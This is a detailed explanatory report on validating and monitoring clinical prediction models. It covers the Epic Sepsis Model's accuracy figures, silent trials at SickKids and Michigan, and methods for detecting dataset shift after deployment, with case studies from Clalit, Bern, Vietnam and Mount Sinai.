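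The absolute figures are harder to interpret. Version 1 had an AUROC of only 0.63 in Michigan's 2021 study but 0.84 at one of these four systems. The 2026 study defined sepsis differently and included everyone seen in the emergency department, many of whom go home within hours and are easy to rank below a septic patient. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for version 2 across all their encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, the patients a ward nurse looks after.

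MetroHealth had the higher AUROC, but PPV was higher at Oregon, where sepsis was more common (6.4% of encounters after exclusions, compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth).

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't use another's. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's 14. Local tuning may be part of the reason, since each site was in effect running its own version of the model.

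Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed almost a third of the septic patients, so the 60% sensitivity applies only to those who remained. If the excluded patients count as missed, the tool detected about 42% of all septic patients at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Many of the excluded patients may have been plainly ill on arrival, in which case an alert would have added little. But a hospital can't rely on the tool to detect sepsis during a patient's first hour in the emergency department.

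#### How much warning the alerts gave

Among patients whom version 2 correctly flagged, the median lead time from the flag to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. In Oregon, the lead was practically zero for about a quarter of these patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before those orders, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, a much smaller drop than Kamran and colleagues had found with version 1.

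Dutta and colleagues reached a similar result at Mass General Brigham, with one exception. Removing scores after the first antibiotic or culture order did not change the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but removing scores after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that there was no significant degradation, but that does not account for this drop. Removing the scores after the lactate order also raised a measure of precision across all thresholds from 0.24 to 0.38, so it probably changed the mix of patients in the comparison too.

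Another problem with the lead times in the four-system study is that staff could see the alerts. If an alert appeared at 9:00 and a doctor ordered antibiotics at 11:00, the software may have recognized sepsis two hours before the doctor did, or the doctor may have taken two hours to respond to the alert. Only a comparison with similar patients who had no alert could distinguish these explanations.

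Lead time before the formal onset of sepsis is even less informative. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Sepsis is presumably easier to spot in a written vignette than on a busy ward, but a tool that alerts two hours before the criteria are met could still be five hours later than these clinicians would have wanted to treat.

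### Counting stays or counting predictions

Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week has several hundred. Researchers can reduce these to one result per stay or judge each prediction separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both methods for 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, where staff could not see the scores. The AUROC was 0.86 when each stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers also muted repeat alerts for eight hours.

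A hypothetical patient meets the sepsis criteria 30 hours after admission. Her score reaches 30 at hour 3, drops to 10, then rises to 40 at hour 28 and stays there. The alert threshold is 25, as in the Tufts study.

To score the stay, the researchers look only at the eight hours before sepsis began and take the highest score, which is 40. They count the patient as a success and leave out the false alarm at hour 3. For a patient without sepsis, they take the highest score from the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

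To evaluate the predictions, they check the patient every hour. At each check they take the highest score from the previous two hours and see whether sepsis begins in the next eight. The high score at hour 3 now counts as a false alarm. The checks from hour 22 to hour 27 are misses, because sepsis is at most eight hours away and the score is still low. Only the checks at hours 28 and 29 correctly warn of sepsis. The patient who previously counted as one success now counts as two correct warnings, six misses and at least one false alarm.

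The researchers then calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. This makes the task even harder, because it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, and 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Scores that are simply higher on arrival can therefore raise an AUROC that combines all hours, because a septic patient's high score from hour 3 can easily exceed someone else's low score from day 3.

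Muting lowers the AUROC further. Tuttle and colleagues think this is because patients who go on to develop sepsis often have early false alarms, which mute later, useful alerts. Suppose another patient has a false alarm at hour 3, which mutes alerts until hour 11, and develops sepsis at hour 12. Her score rises again at hour 9, but no alert is sent. An AUROC of 0.53 may understate the model's usefulness on the ward, though, because the muted alert may not matter if the first one led a nurse to watch the patient more closely.

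#### Why the four-system study found higher values

Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours and 0.75 to 0.85 within twelve, well above the 0.62 at Tufts. One difference is that the four systems had tuned the model to their own patients, while Tufts ran the general version. Mass General Brigham also trained its model locally, and its AUROC for individual predictions was 0.84 with the same eight-hour horizon as Tufts.

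Tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The untuned model's stay-level AUROC of 0.86 falls in the middle of the range for the four tuned sites, so it ranked whole stays about as well as the tuned models did. The time horizon looks even less important, because the four-system results hardly changed between four and twelve hours, and eight hours lies between them. The remaining explanation is the averaging. Wong and colleagues give one AUROC per site for each horizon, apparently with all hours pooled, and the contrast between early and late scores raises a pooled figure. These results don't show exactly how much each cause contributed, and finding out would require scoring one hospital's data both ways.

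The right way to count depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch can reasonably use the results for whole stays. A nurse who sees an alert needs to know whether it is likely to be true, and the prediction-level figures come closer to showing that.

### How many alerts a ward would get

At Tufts, six stays were falsely flagged for every one correctly flagged, a PPV of 14.5%. When each prediction was counted separately, the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Some of those 24 would be the same high score counted again an hour later, so a nurse would not necessarily be interrupted 24 times. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next twelve hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

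A single threshold also produces different error rates at different ages. At Tufts, the threshold of 25 flagged about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it raised few false alarms, but its sensitivity was only 35%, compared with 62% overall. The 35% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 54 cases.

Epic defends its model's alert burden by pointing out that hospitals already have false alarms. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company's nursing director says its own analysis found that the model triggered alerts for 27% fewer patients than common scoring methods such as SIRS, a checklist of signs of inflammation. UCHealth in Colorado had 19% fewer alerts than with its previous warning score. Epic's point is fair, and it also applies to version 2, which Wong and colleagues judge to be better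 than SIRS. A hospital choosing between Epic's model and SIRS should compare them on its own patients at the same sensitivity.

### Cases that a validation study cannot count

External validation revealed most of the problems with version 1. It showed that the vendor's accuracy figures did not hold in Michigan, that the billing definition had made the model look better than it was, and that staff would face many alerts for few late-treated patients. The researchers needed only records that the hospital already held, so hospitals could have learned this before switching the tool on, without exposing anyone to the alerts.

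Some failures can't be detected even with good records. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If the software gives a septic patient a low score and the doctors also miss the infection, nobody orders either, and the patient counts as a true negative. A warning may matter most for these patients. Experienced doctors could find some of them by reviewing a sample of charts from patients with low scores, especially those who died.

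An alert can also change the records that researchers later use to evaluate it. If a false alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient may meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the alert would then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They found that sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to past levels after the switch, which is reassuring, although version 1 was already sending alerts in those earlier years.

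Accuracy figures also don't measure what staff do with an alert. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure effects on deaths or other outcomes. To learn whether an alert helps patients, researchers have to compare care with and without it, as physicians at MetroHealth did in their emergency department.

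## Silent trials that run a model live without showing its output

Before a tool's alerts can affect care, a hospital can test it in a silent trial, running it on current patients but hiding the output from the staff treating them. The Tufts hospitals did this with Epic's sepsis scores. In a silent trial, the tool has to use whatever data are available at the time of each prediction, whereas a test on stored records uses data that people have since completed and corrected.

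### From a live feed to a decision

The hospital first connects the model to its live records and chooses what will trigger a prediction. *DEPLOYR* describes 12 models that predicted whether a laboratory result would be abnormal. Each ran when a clinician signed the order for the test. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model estimated children's length of stay as they were admitted. It ran on 1,052 admissions over six months, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

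The software stores each score but hides it from the treating staff, who care for patients as usual. The score therefore can't alter the records that researchers later use to judge it.

The researchers then wait for outcomes, which takes hours for a blood test but can take years for other outcomes. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model at Amsterdam UMC that runs each morning on the day's cardiology outpatients and predicts unplanned hospitalisation or death within two years, so researchers can't fully check the first morning's scores until two years later.

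Once the outcomes are known, the researchers calculate the same accuracy figures as in the retrospective test and look for the cause of any difference. Sometimes the mix of patients has changed. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, a hospital silently ran a chest X-ray model on 375 scans in May and June 2020. Patients deteriorated within four days of 10.1% of these scans, compared with 20.3% in the stored test data. A drop that large would lower a tool's PPV even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

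After a silent trial, the hospital decides whether to go ahead, repair the model or drop it. The decision is harder to manipulate if the hospital set a target beforehand. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation sets targets relative to standard practice before it develops a model, and only models that pass retrospective tests go on to silent mode. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that silent trial results can also help a hospital choose its alert threshold. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as a step before randomised trials, which are expensive.

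### A change of file format at SickKids

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that did well on old images and then failed on new ones. The team built it at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Some cases resolve without treatment, but doctors may repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years and sometimes add tests that involve radiation and a catheter. The model used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys were obstructed, meaning the child would eventually need surgery.

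On a random fifth of the original images, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on images from current clinic visits without telling the clinicians the results. On these 523 kidney scans from 150 children, its AUROC was 0.50. It labelled every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

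Several differences could explain the model's poor performance in the silent trial. The children were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and 42% of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, up from 36%. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The scanners had also changed, with Philips machines producing 23% of the images, down from 60%.

The main cause was a difference in the image files. The original images were processed jpegs and the new ones were pngs, and the two still looked different after the same cropping and normalisation. When the researchers saved the new images as jpegs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.84 without any new training images.

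That didn't fully repair the model. Its specificity on the same scans was still only 26%, so it would have flagged nearly three-quarters of the kidneys that did not need surgery. The researchers had used these scans to find the fault, so they needed new ones for a fair test. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans. The AUROC was 0.92, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 52%, and about one flag in five would have been correct.

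Kwong and colleagues also checked the final model by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group that included obstructed kidneys. For girls it was 100%, but only six of the obstructed scans came from girls, so the check could reveal only a severe failure. A model that missed a third of such cases would still detect all six about one time in eleven.

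If SickKids had put the first version into use, doctors would probably have noticed the fault quickly, since the model flagged everyone. A format change that raised every score slightly would have been harder for them to spot, but the silent trial could have caught that too, because the researchers compared the scores with outcomes.

### Live and stored data at Michigan

The SickKids team found its data problem after its model's performance collapsed. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) looked for the causes of a much smaller drop at the University of Michigan. Their model predicted each day whether a hospital patient would develop a gut infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals. They had built and tested it on a research database that receives data between a day and a week after staff enter them. For live use, they built a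 second feed with a delay of less than eight hours. They then ran the model on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing staff the scores.

They later extracted the same patients' data from the research database, which gave them three results to compare. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so a lower score is better.

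| Data given to the model | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Research database, 2019–20 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Research database, 2020–21 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed, 2020–21 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The AUROC fell by 0.011 between the first row and the last. The middle row splits that loss in two:

Change over time = 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005

Difference between database and live feed = 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

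The first line compares two years of data from the same database, and the second compares two versions of the same patients' data. Performance improved slightly over time, but the live feed reduced it by more than that. The Brier score, however, worsened by 0.023 because of time and by only 0.003 because of the feed.

In their abstract, Ötles and colleagues attribute the performance gap mainly to the difference in data infrastructure. That is true only of the AUROC, and even there the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the total loss in AUROC ran from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no real loss. The predicted risks were also much too high throughout. Fewer than 1% of patients developed the infection, and a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.7% would have had a Brier score of about 0.007. A hospital could use these scores to rank patients, but not as probabilities.

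The change would have been more noticeable on a ward than it looks from the AUROC. At a fixed threshold, the PPV fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, which means that false alerts rose from about 27 to about 37 for each true one.

The live and stored versions of a record differ because staff keep editing it. A nurse might take a temperature at 6:00, enter it at 10:00 and record the time as 6:00. A model tested later on the stored record would then use that temperature for a prediction at 8:00, but a live model could not have had it until 10:00. At Michigan, the end dates of medications changed as doctors revised their plans, and the flags that mark laboratory results as abnormal could arrive up to a day after the results. The live and stored data feeds also processed patients' locations differently. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 20% differed between the live and stored versions on more than 1% of patient-days.

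Most of these differences had little effect. To find the ones that mattered, the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the stored version and recalculated the AUROC. In data from the first half of the trial, replacing patients' medication histories raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, and no other replacement raised it by more than 0.005. The researchers then switched from drug orders, which doctors often cancel or change, to records of the drugs patients had received. They could not have found this problem with the research database alone.

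### What published silent trials measure

Few published silent trials seem to go this far. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, identified 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUROC and PPV. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was clinically true of the hospital's patients, and those that did varied in thoroughness. The articles also focused less on how people would use the tool, or on involving patients and staff in the trial. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov said some trials used measures with no clinical value.

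McCradden and colleagues list local fairness checks among the neglected uses of silent trials. Reports of data failures also matter, because readers can't tell from an AUROC alone whether a model ran every day. Ötles and colleagues disclosed that their model failed to run on 10 of 356 days.

The published trials may also give too favourable a picture. In the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, Melissa McCradden, a bioethicist who worked at SickKids, calls the hospital's silent trial the "algorithm graveyard". If hospitals seldom write up the models they reject, a review of published articles will mostly find the ones that passed.

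McCradden leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group developing guidance for silent trials. The group proposes a broader "translational trial", which would also examine how people use the tool, whether it fits the hospital's systems, what it costs, and its legal, ethical and environmental implications. According to the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), the group planned to review the literature, interview people about current practice, survey experts and produce practical resources for hospitals. There were still no formal guidelines in February 2026, when McCradden said silent trials should become mandatory.

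A mandate would be hard on small hospitals. Kwong and colleagues say that a silent trial needs enough patients, people with AI expertise, data storage and a clinician who can secure funding. The Toronto and Michigan results are good evidence for requiring hospitals to test accuracy on the live feed. There is less evidence that adding economic and environmental assessments would prevent harm. A hospital that had to do those as well might do the basic checks badly.

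### Harms that stay hidden and failures that take time

Automation bias can't appear in a silent trial, because clinicians have no advice to follow. It also can't show whether alerts interrupt nurses at bad moments or draw doctors away from other patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* leaves automation bias, overrides and effects on workflow to later studies in which clinicians see the output. Researchers can test some practical matters earlier. At SickKids, untrained users could get a prediction in less than a minute, but that doesn't show whether they would believe a wrong one.

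The next SickKids trial should help with that question. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, a clinician first writes down a plan, then sees the model's prediction and can change the plan. A senior clinician who doesn't know whether the plan changed makes the final decision. The researchers can therefore see when the prediction changed the first clinician's plan, and the senior clinician provides some protection against a bad change.

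Detecting rare failures takes many patients. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of missing it, and a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of cases, which is usually much smaller than the number of patients. The COVID-19 trial had 38 scans followed by deterioration. If the model had flagged 80% of them, the margin of error would have been about 13 percentage points.

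The length of a silent trial matters as well as the number of patients. Michigan's feed problems occurred between mid-December and February, five months or more after the trial began. A three-month trial would have ended in October, before they occurred. Even after a year-long trial, a model still needs checks after launch.

### Withholding a score that may be right

Suppose a hidden score rates a patient as very high risk at 2:00, nobody on the ward is worried, and the patient dies at 6:00. The hospital had a warning that it kept from the people who could have acted on it.

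During a silent trial, the hospital does not yet know whether the model's warnings are worth acting on, and patients receive the same care as they would without the tool. Kwong and colleagues argue that researchers are ethically obliged to evaluate AI in a minimal-risk setting first. If SickKids doctors had trusted the first version of the kidney model, they might have sent infants for painful tests they did not need. At Michigan, about 97 of every 100 flagged patients did not develop the infection.

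The case for hiding a model's output gets weaker as good results accumulate. After six months of accurate predictions, the hospital has some reason to believe the next one, though it still doesn't know whether showing the scores would help. A trial long enough to find rare faults will also hide more correct warnings. A hospital can limit this problem by fixing the trial's length in advance, scheduling a review partway through and setting a rule for stopping early. It can then introduce the tool in stages. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a trial with a staggered rollout at 13 centres. Its investigators consider this design useful when it would be contentious to withhold a tool that is probably beneficial.

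Someone could watch the hidden scores and phone the ward about the patients with the worst ones. That might save a patient, but the trial would no longer be silent. The calls would alter the outcomes the researchers were counting, and staff would be responding to a threshold nobody had tested. A researcher who opens a chart and finds an overlooked test result should still tell the ward, whatever the model predicted.

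Patients may also object to researchers using their records without asking. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* finds three conditions common to international guidelines for research without consent: the study would not otherwise be feasible, it has important social value, and the risk is minimal. A silent trial doesn't change treatment, so the main remaining risk is to privacy. Of 44 families at SickKids who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their care, while others worried that it would replace contact with their doctor or felt they knew too little about it. Harvard AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that researchers should at least tell patients when an AI trial using their data may affect clinical decisions, which a silent trial cannot do while its scores are hidden from staff.

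## Monitoring tools in use for dataset shift and silent failure

A silent trial ends when the hospital turns the alerts on, but the hospital keeps changing after that. Laboratories buy new equipment, doctors adopt new treatments and different patients arrive. Monitoring means checking a tool for as long as staff use it. A hospital can watch the model's inputs, its scores and, eventually, patients' outcomes, though no single check catches every kind of dataset shift.

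### Three kinds of shift

X stands for a patient's inputs, such as age and lactate, and Y for the outcome, such as sepsis. P(X) is how common each combination of inputs is, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(Y ∣ X) is the risk of the outcome among patients with particular inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three kinds of shift by what changes between the developers' data (subscript 0) and today's data (subscript 1).

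| | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P₁(X) ≠ P₀(X) | P₁(Y ∣ X) = P₀(Y ∣ X) | A model built on elderly patients now scores younger ones |
| Label shift | P₁(Y) ≠ P₀(Y) | P₁(X ∣ Y) = P₀(X ∣ Y) | Flu becomes more common in winter |
| Concept drift | P₁(Y ∣ X) ≠ P₀(Y ∣ X) | P₁(X) = P₀(X) | A new treatment changes the course of a disease |

With covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but a 40-year-old with a given lactate level has the same risk as before. With label shift, the proportion of patients with the condition changes, but those who have it look the same as before. With concept drift, the risk changes for patients with the same recorded data.

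Label shift can spoil calibration without affecting the AUROC. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, moved to one where 20% do. If nothing else differs, every patient's odds of sepsis go up by the same factor:

(0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 2.25

Every predicted risk is too low. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has an actual risk of 20%, and one with a predicted risk of 30% has an actual risk of 49%.

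Real shifts are usually mixed. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* follows a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients at high risk of hospital admission or death. Between 2016 and 2021, the score's PPV fell and its false-positive rate rose, with pronounced changes during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers link this partly to the outcome becoming less common. That change alone (pure label shift) would lower the PPV but leave the false-positive rate unchanged, so something else must have changed too. The researchers also found shifts in key patient characteristics.

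The kind of shift can depend on the model's inputs. A new cancer unit causes mostly covariate shift for a model whose inputs include chemotherapy status, but concept drift for a model that uses only blood counts.

### Tracking the inputs

The simplest monitor compares each input's recent values with those from a reference period. It needs no outcomes, so it can start on the day the tool does. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, describe software that uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap:

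distance = √[½ Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q ÷ m)]

Here p and q are the shares of results in each category in the two periods, and m is the average of p and q. If the share of high lactate results doubled from 20% to 40%, the distance would be 0.19. If a renamed test made every result go missing, the distance would be 1. Someone still has to decide how large a distance should trigger an investigation, and the distance does not measure whether the change affects patients.

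Noori and colleagues describe a model that Clalit Health Services in Israel uses to help nurses decide which chronically ill patients to follow up. The model uses 48 inputs to predict hospital admission over the next year. In mid-2023, the monitoring system flagged a change in patients' latest results for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), a blood test. Investigators traced the change to a new testing kit that Clalit had introduced in March. It appeared gradually because patients' values were updated only when they came in for tests.

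The alarm correctly detected a fault, but the fault had little effect on the risk scores. Noori and colleagues recalculated the scores with and without a correction for the kit. After 18 months, the two scores differed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. As the researchers point out, the same change in a more influential input could have mattered more. A monitor that looks only at inputs would raise the same alarm in both cases.

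With 48 inputs, false alarms also add up. If a hospital tested each input every month with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would expect 2.4 false alarms a month. If the inputs varied independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month would be 91%. A stricter limit reduces false alarms but misses more small changes.

With hundreds of thousands of patients, a statistical test picks up differences too small to matter, but it may miss real ones when there are few patients and many inputs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses the second problem for tests that compare all the inputs together. Testing the inputs can't reveal pure concept drift at any sample size, because the inputs don't change.

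### Waiting for the outcomes

Once patient outcomes are known, a hospital can recalculate AUROC and calibration and compare them with the figures from validation. Dolin and colleagues propose that the hospital first set the largest drop in performance it could accept clinically, then test whether the actual drop is bigger, which avoids alarms over trivial changes.

The wait for outcomes can be long. Clalit's model predicts admissions over a year, so the full outcomes for predictions made in March 2023 were not available until March 2024. The input monitor had detected the new kit within months.

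The choice of measure also matters. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which discrimination held steady while calibration got worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* shows how such a gap could affect a hospital's bed planning. The model, trained on data from 2016 and 2017, predicted which emergency patients would be admitted. Its AUROC was 0.860 in the training data and averaged 0.875 in simulated use from 2018 to 2023, but the average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42 between the two periods.

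The 0.04 makes the model look better than it is because it comes from the training data. A manager who saw only the AUROC would still have thought the model was improving slightly. Retraining every six months raised the average AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave 0.892, so more frequent retraining did not improve the AUROC.

Monthly estimates of a tool's sensitivity are unreliable when there are few cases. If a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and 3.3% have sepsis, it has 33 cases a month. If the tool's true sensitivity is 60%, the monthly estimate has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, the hospital would need about 190 cases, or nearly six months of data.

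#### Adding up small changes

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of deviations, so that a small but lasting change eventually stands out. After each period, the hospital updates the total S:

new S = max(0, old S + observed value − expected value − allowance)

The allowance absorbs ordinary variation, and the chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit. Suppose a tool normally misses 40% of cases, and the monthly figure has a standard deviation of 8 points. The hospital sets the allowance at 4 points and the limit at 32. If the miss rate rises to 54% and stays there, S climbs to 10, 20, 30 and then 40, triggering the alarm in the fourth month. No single month would have stood out, because 54% is less than two standard deviations above normal.

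Even when nothing is wrong, random variation will eventually push the total over the limit. Noori and colleagues at the University Hospital of Bern monitored the gap in AUROC between men and women for a tool that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care. Their chart had the same proportions, with an allowance of half a standard deviation and a limit of four standard deviations. In early February 2026 the gap peaked at 0.311 and the chart's total reached 0.231, just over the limit of 0.225. It then fell back, and the researchers attributed the spike to small groups of patients.

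They are probably right. The pilot included 64 women over 114 days, or about ten for each 18-day period on the chart. The team had also estimated normal variation from only the first two periods, so the limit was very uncertain. But over the whole pilot, the tool's AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men, so the end of the alarm doesn't show that it works equally well for both sexes.

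### Tests that need no outcomes

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method meant to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones before outcomes arrive. D3M trains a model in a way that also produces many slightly different versions of it, all consistent with the original data. The researchers draw repeated samples of patients like those in that data, measure how often each version disagrees with the main model, and record the highest rate in each sample. Later they calculate the same figure for a batch of new patients. If it exceeds, say, 95% of the earlier figures, the monitor raises an alarm.

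The versions tend to agree about familiar patients and disagree about unfamiliar ones. If a hospital starts admitting more patients of a kind the model already handles well, an ordinary input monitor will flag the change, but D3M should not.

With a 95% cut-off, a hospital that ran the test every week would get two or three false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. The method's guarantees also depend on assumptions about the kind of shift. The method needs a model that learns by gradient descent, as neural networks do, so it can't be used with models made of decision trees, such as Clalit's and version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. Like input tracking, it can't detect pure concept drift, because the same inputs still produce the same scores even if patients' outcomes have changed.

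#### Alert counts during COVID-19

Counting alerts is a cruder check that also doesn't require outcome data. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted Epic's sepsis alerts across four health systems around the start of the pandemic, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
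|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. If the same 953 patients had triggered alerts among the 6,634 who remained, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day, an increase of 43%.

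The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The alert count supports their complaint, but it can't show whether the extra alerts were wrong, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. COVID-19 patients were often very ill, and some alerts may have been right about the danger but tied to a treatment plan for bacterial sepsis. Hospitals may therefore need to plan the response to an alert as carefully as the alert itself. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was easier to act on when hospitals had linked it to a procedure for correcting problems.

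### What the MedLog records showed

A hospital investigating a warning sign needs to know what the model received and produced at the time. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard record that software creates each time a model runs. Its nine fields cover the time and setting, the model's version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps, the outputs, the outcome and any feedback. The researchers used it in four places, including San Diego, where it logged a language model that helps with sepsis quality reporting.

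#### Old lactate results in Bern

The Bern tool, BEACON, recalculates the risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes. Doctors in the intensive care unit had noticed frequent alarms just after patients arrived. Records from 212 admissions confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, at similar rates in patients who later deteriorated and those who did not. The hospital stopped sending alerts to doctors during that hour.

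The records also showed that the model gave lower risk scores when the last lactate result was older, a problem nobody at the bedside could see. Among patients who went into circulatory failure within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to use a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A doctor who saw the score fall as the result aged could easily have thought the patient was improving.

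BEACON's developers had tested for this effect by resampling the stored test data so that measurements came at even intervals, and found only a minor effect. But they had labelled moments with no blood pressure or lactate measurement "ambiguous" and left them out of both training and testing. This is understandable, since the definition of circulatory failure includes a lactate above 2 mmol/L, which is hard to judge without a measurement. But the last result was also likely to be oldest at those moments, so the test excluded the situations in which the effect was strongest.

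The live comparison is also imperfect because it covers different patients at different times, and some of those with old lactate results may have looked healthier in other ways. Still, all of them were within eight hours of circulatory failure, so an average predicted risk of 1% was far too low.

Alerts may also affect which patients have recent data. In the four hours after a circulatory-failure alarm, patients had a 74% chance of a new lactate test, compared with 60% at other times. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may have noticed the deterioration themselves. But if alerts do prompt tests, an old result could keep a patient's score too low to trigger an alert, making a new test less likely.

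#### Recovery from tetanus in Ho Chi Minh City

In Vietnam, a model used signals from a wearable pulse sensor to predict worsening tetanus in 15 patients. Alerts increased as patients got worse, but stayed frequent as they recovered. Most training patients came from studies that recorded no signals after the fifth day in hospital, so the training data covered little of recovery, which can take weeks or months.

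The model's confidence also varied with the time of day. At night, 39.8% of alerts had a probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% during the day. Noori and colleagues suggest that daytime nursing care and procedures disturb the signal. If so, a single alert threshold would perform differently by day and by night.

A study clinician who was not treating the patients judged the alerts as they came in. For one patient, the clinician dismissed or was unsure about five alerts in the six hours before staff recognised the most severe grade of tetanus. A hospital that treated this feedback as correct would have counted five possible early warnings against the model. The log had a bigger gap. It recorded only predictions above 50%, so it could show false alarms but not deterioration that the model missed.

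#### Missed appointments in New York

The Mount Sinai Health System in New York uses an Epic model to predict which patients will miss appointments. The model was developed on appointments from 2014 to 2017. Between May and December 2025, MedLog collected 2.9 million of its predictions, which had an overall AUROC of 0.646.

The model predicted that 31.7% of evening patients would miss their appointments, but 58.5% did. At other times of day, it overestimated absences by 5 to 13 percentage points. Women's health made up 42.2% of evening appointments and only 5.9% of the rest, so the evening patients differed from most patients in the data. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the 27-point error changed the overall average by about 0.02 points.

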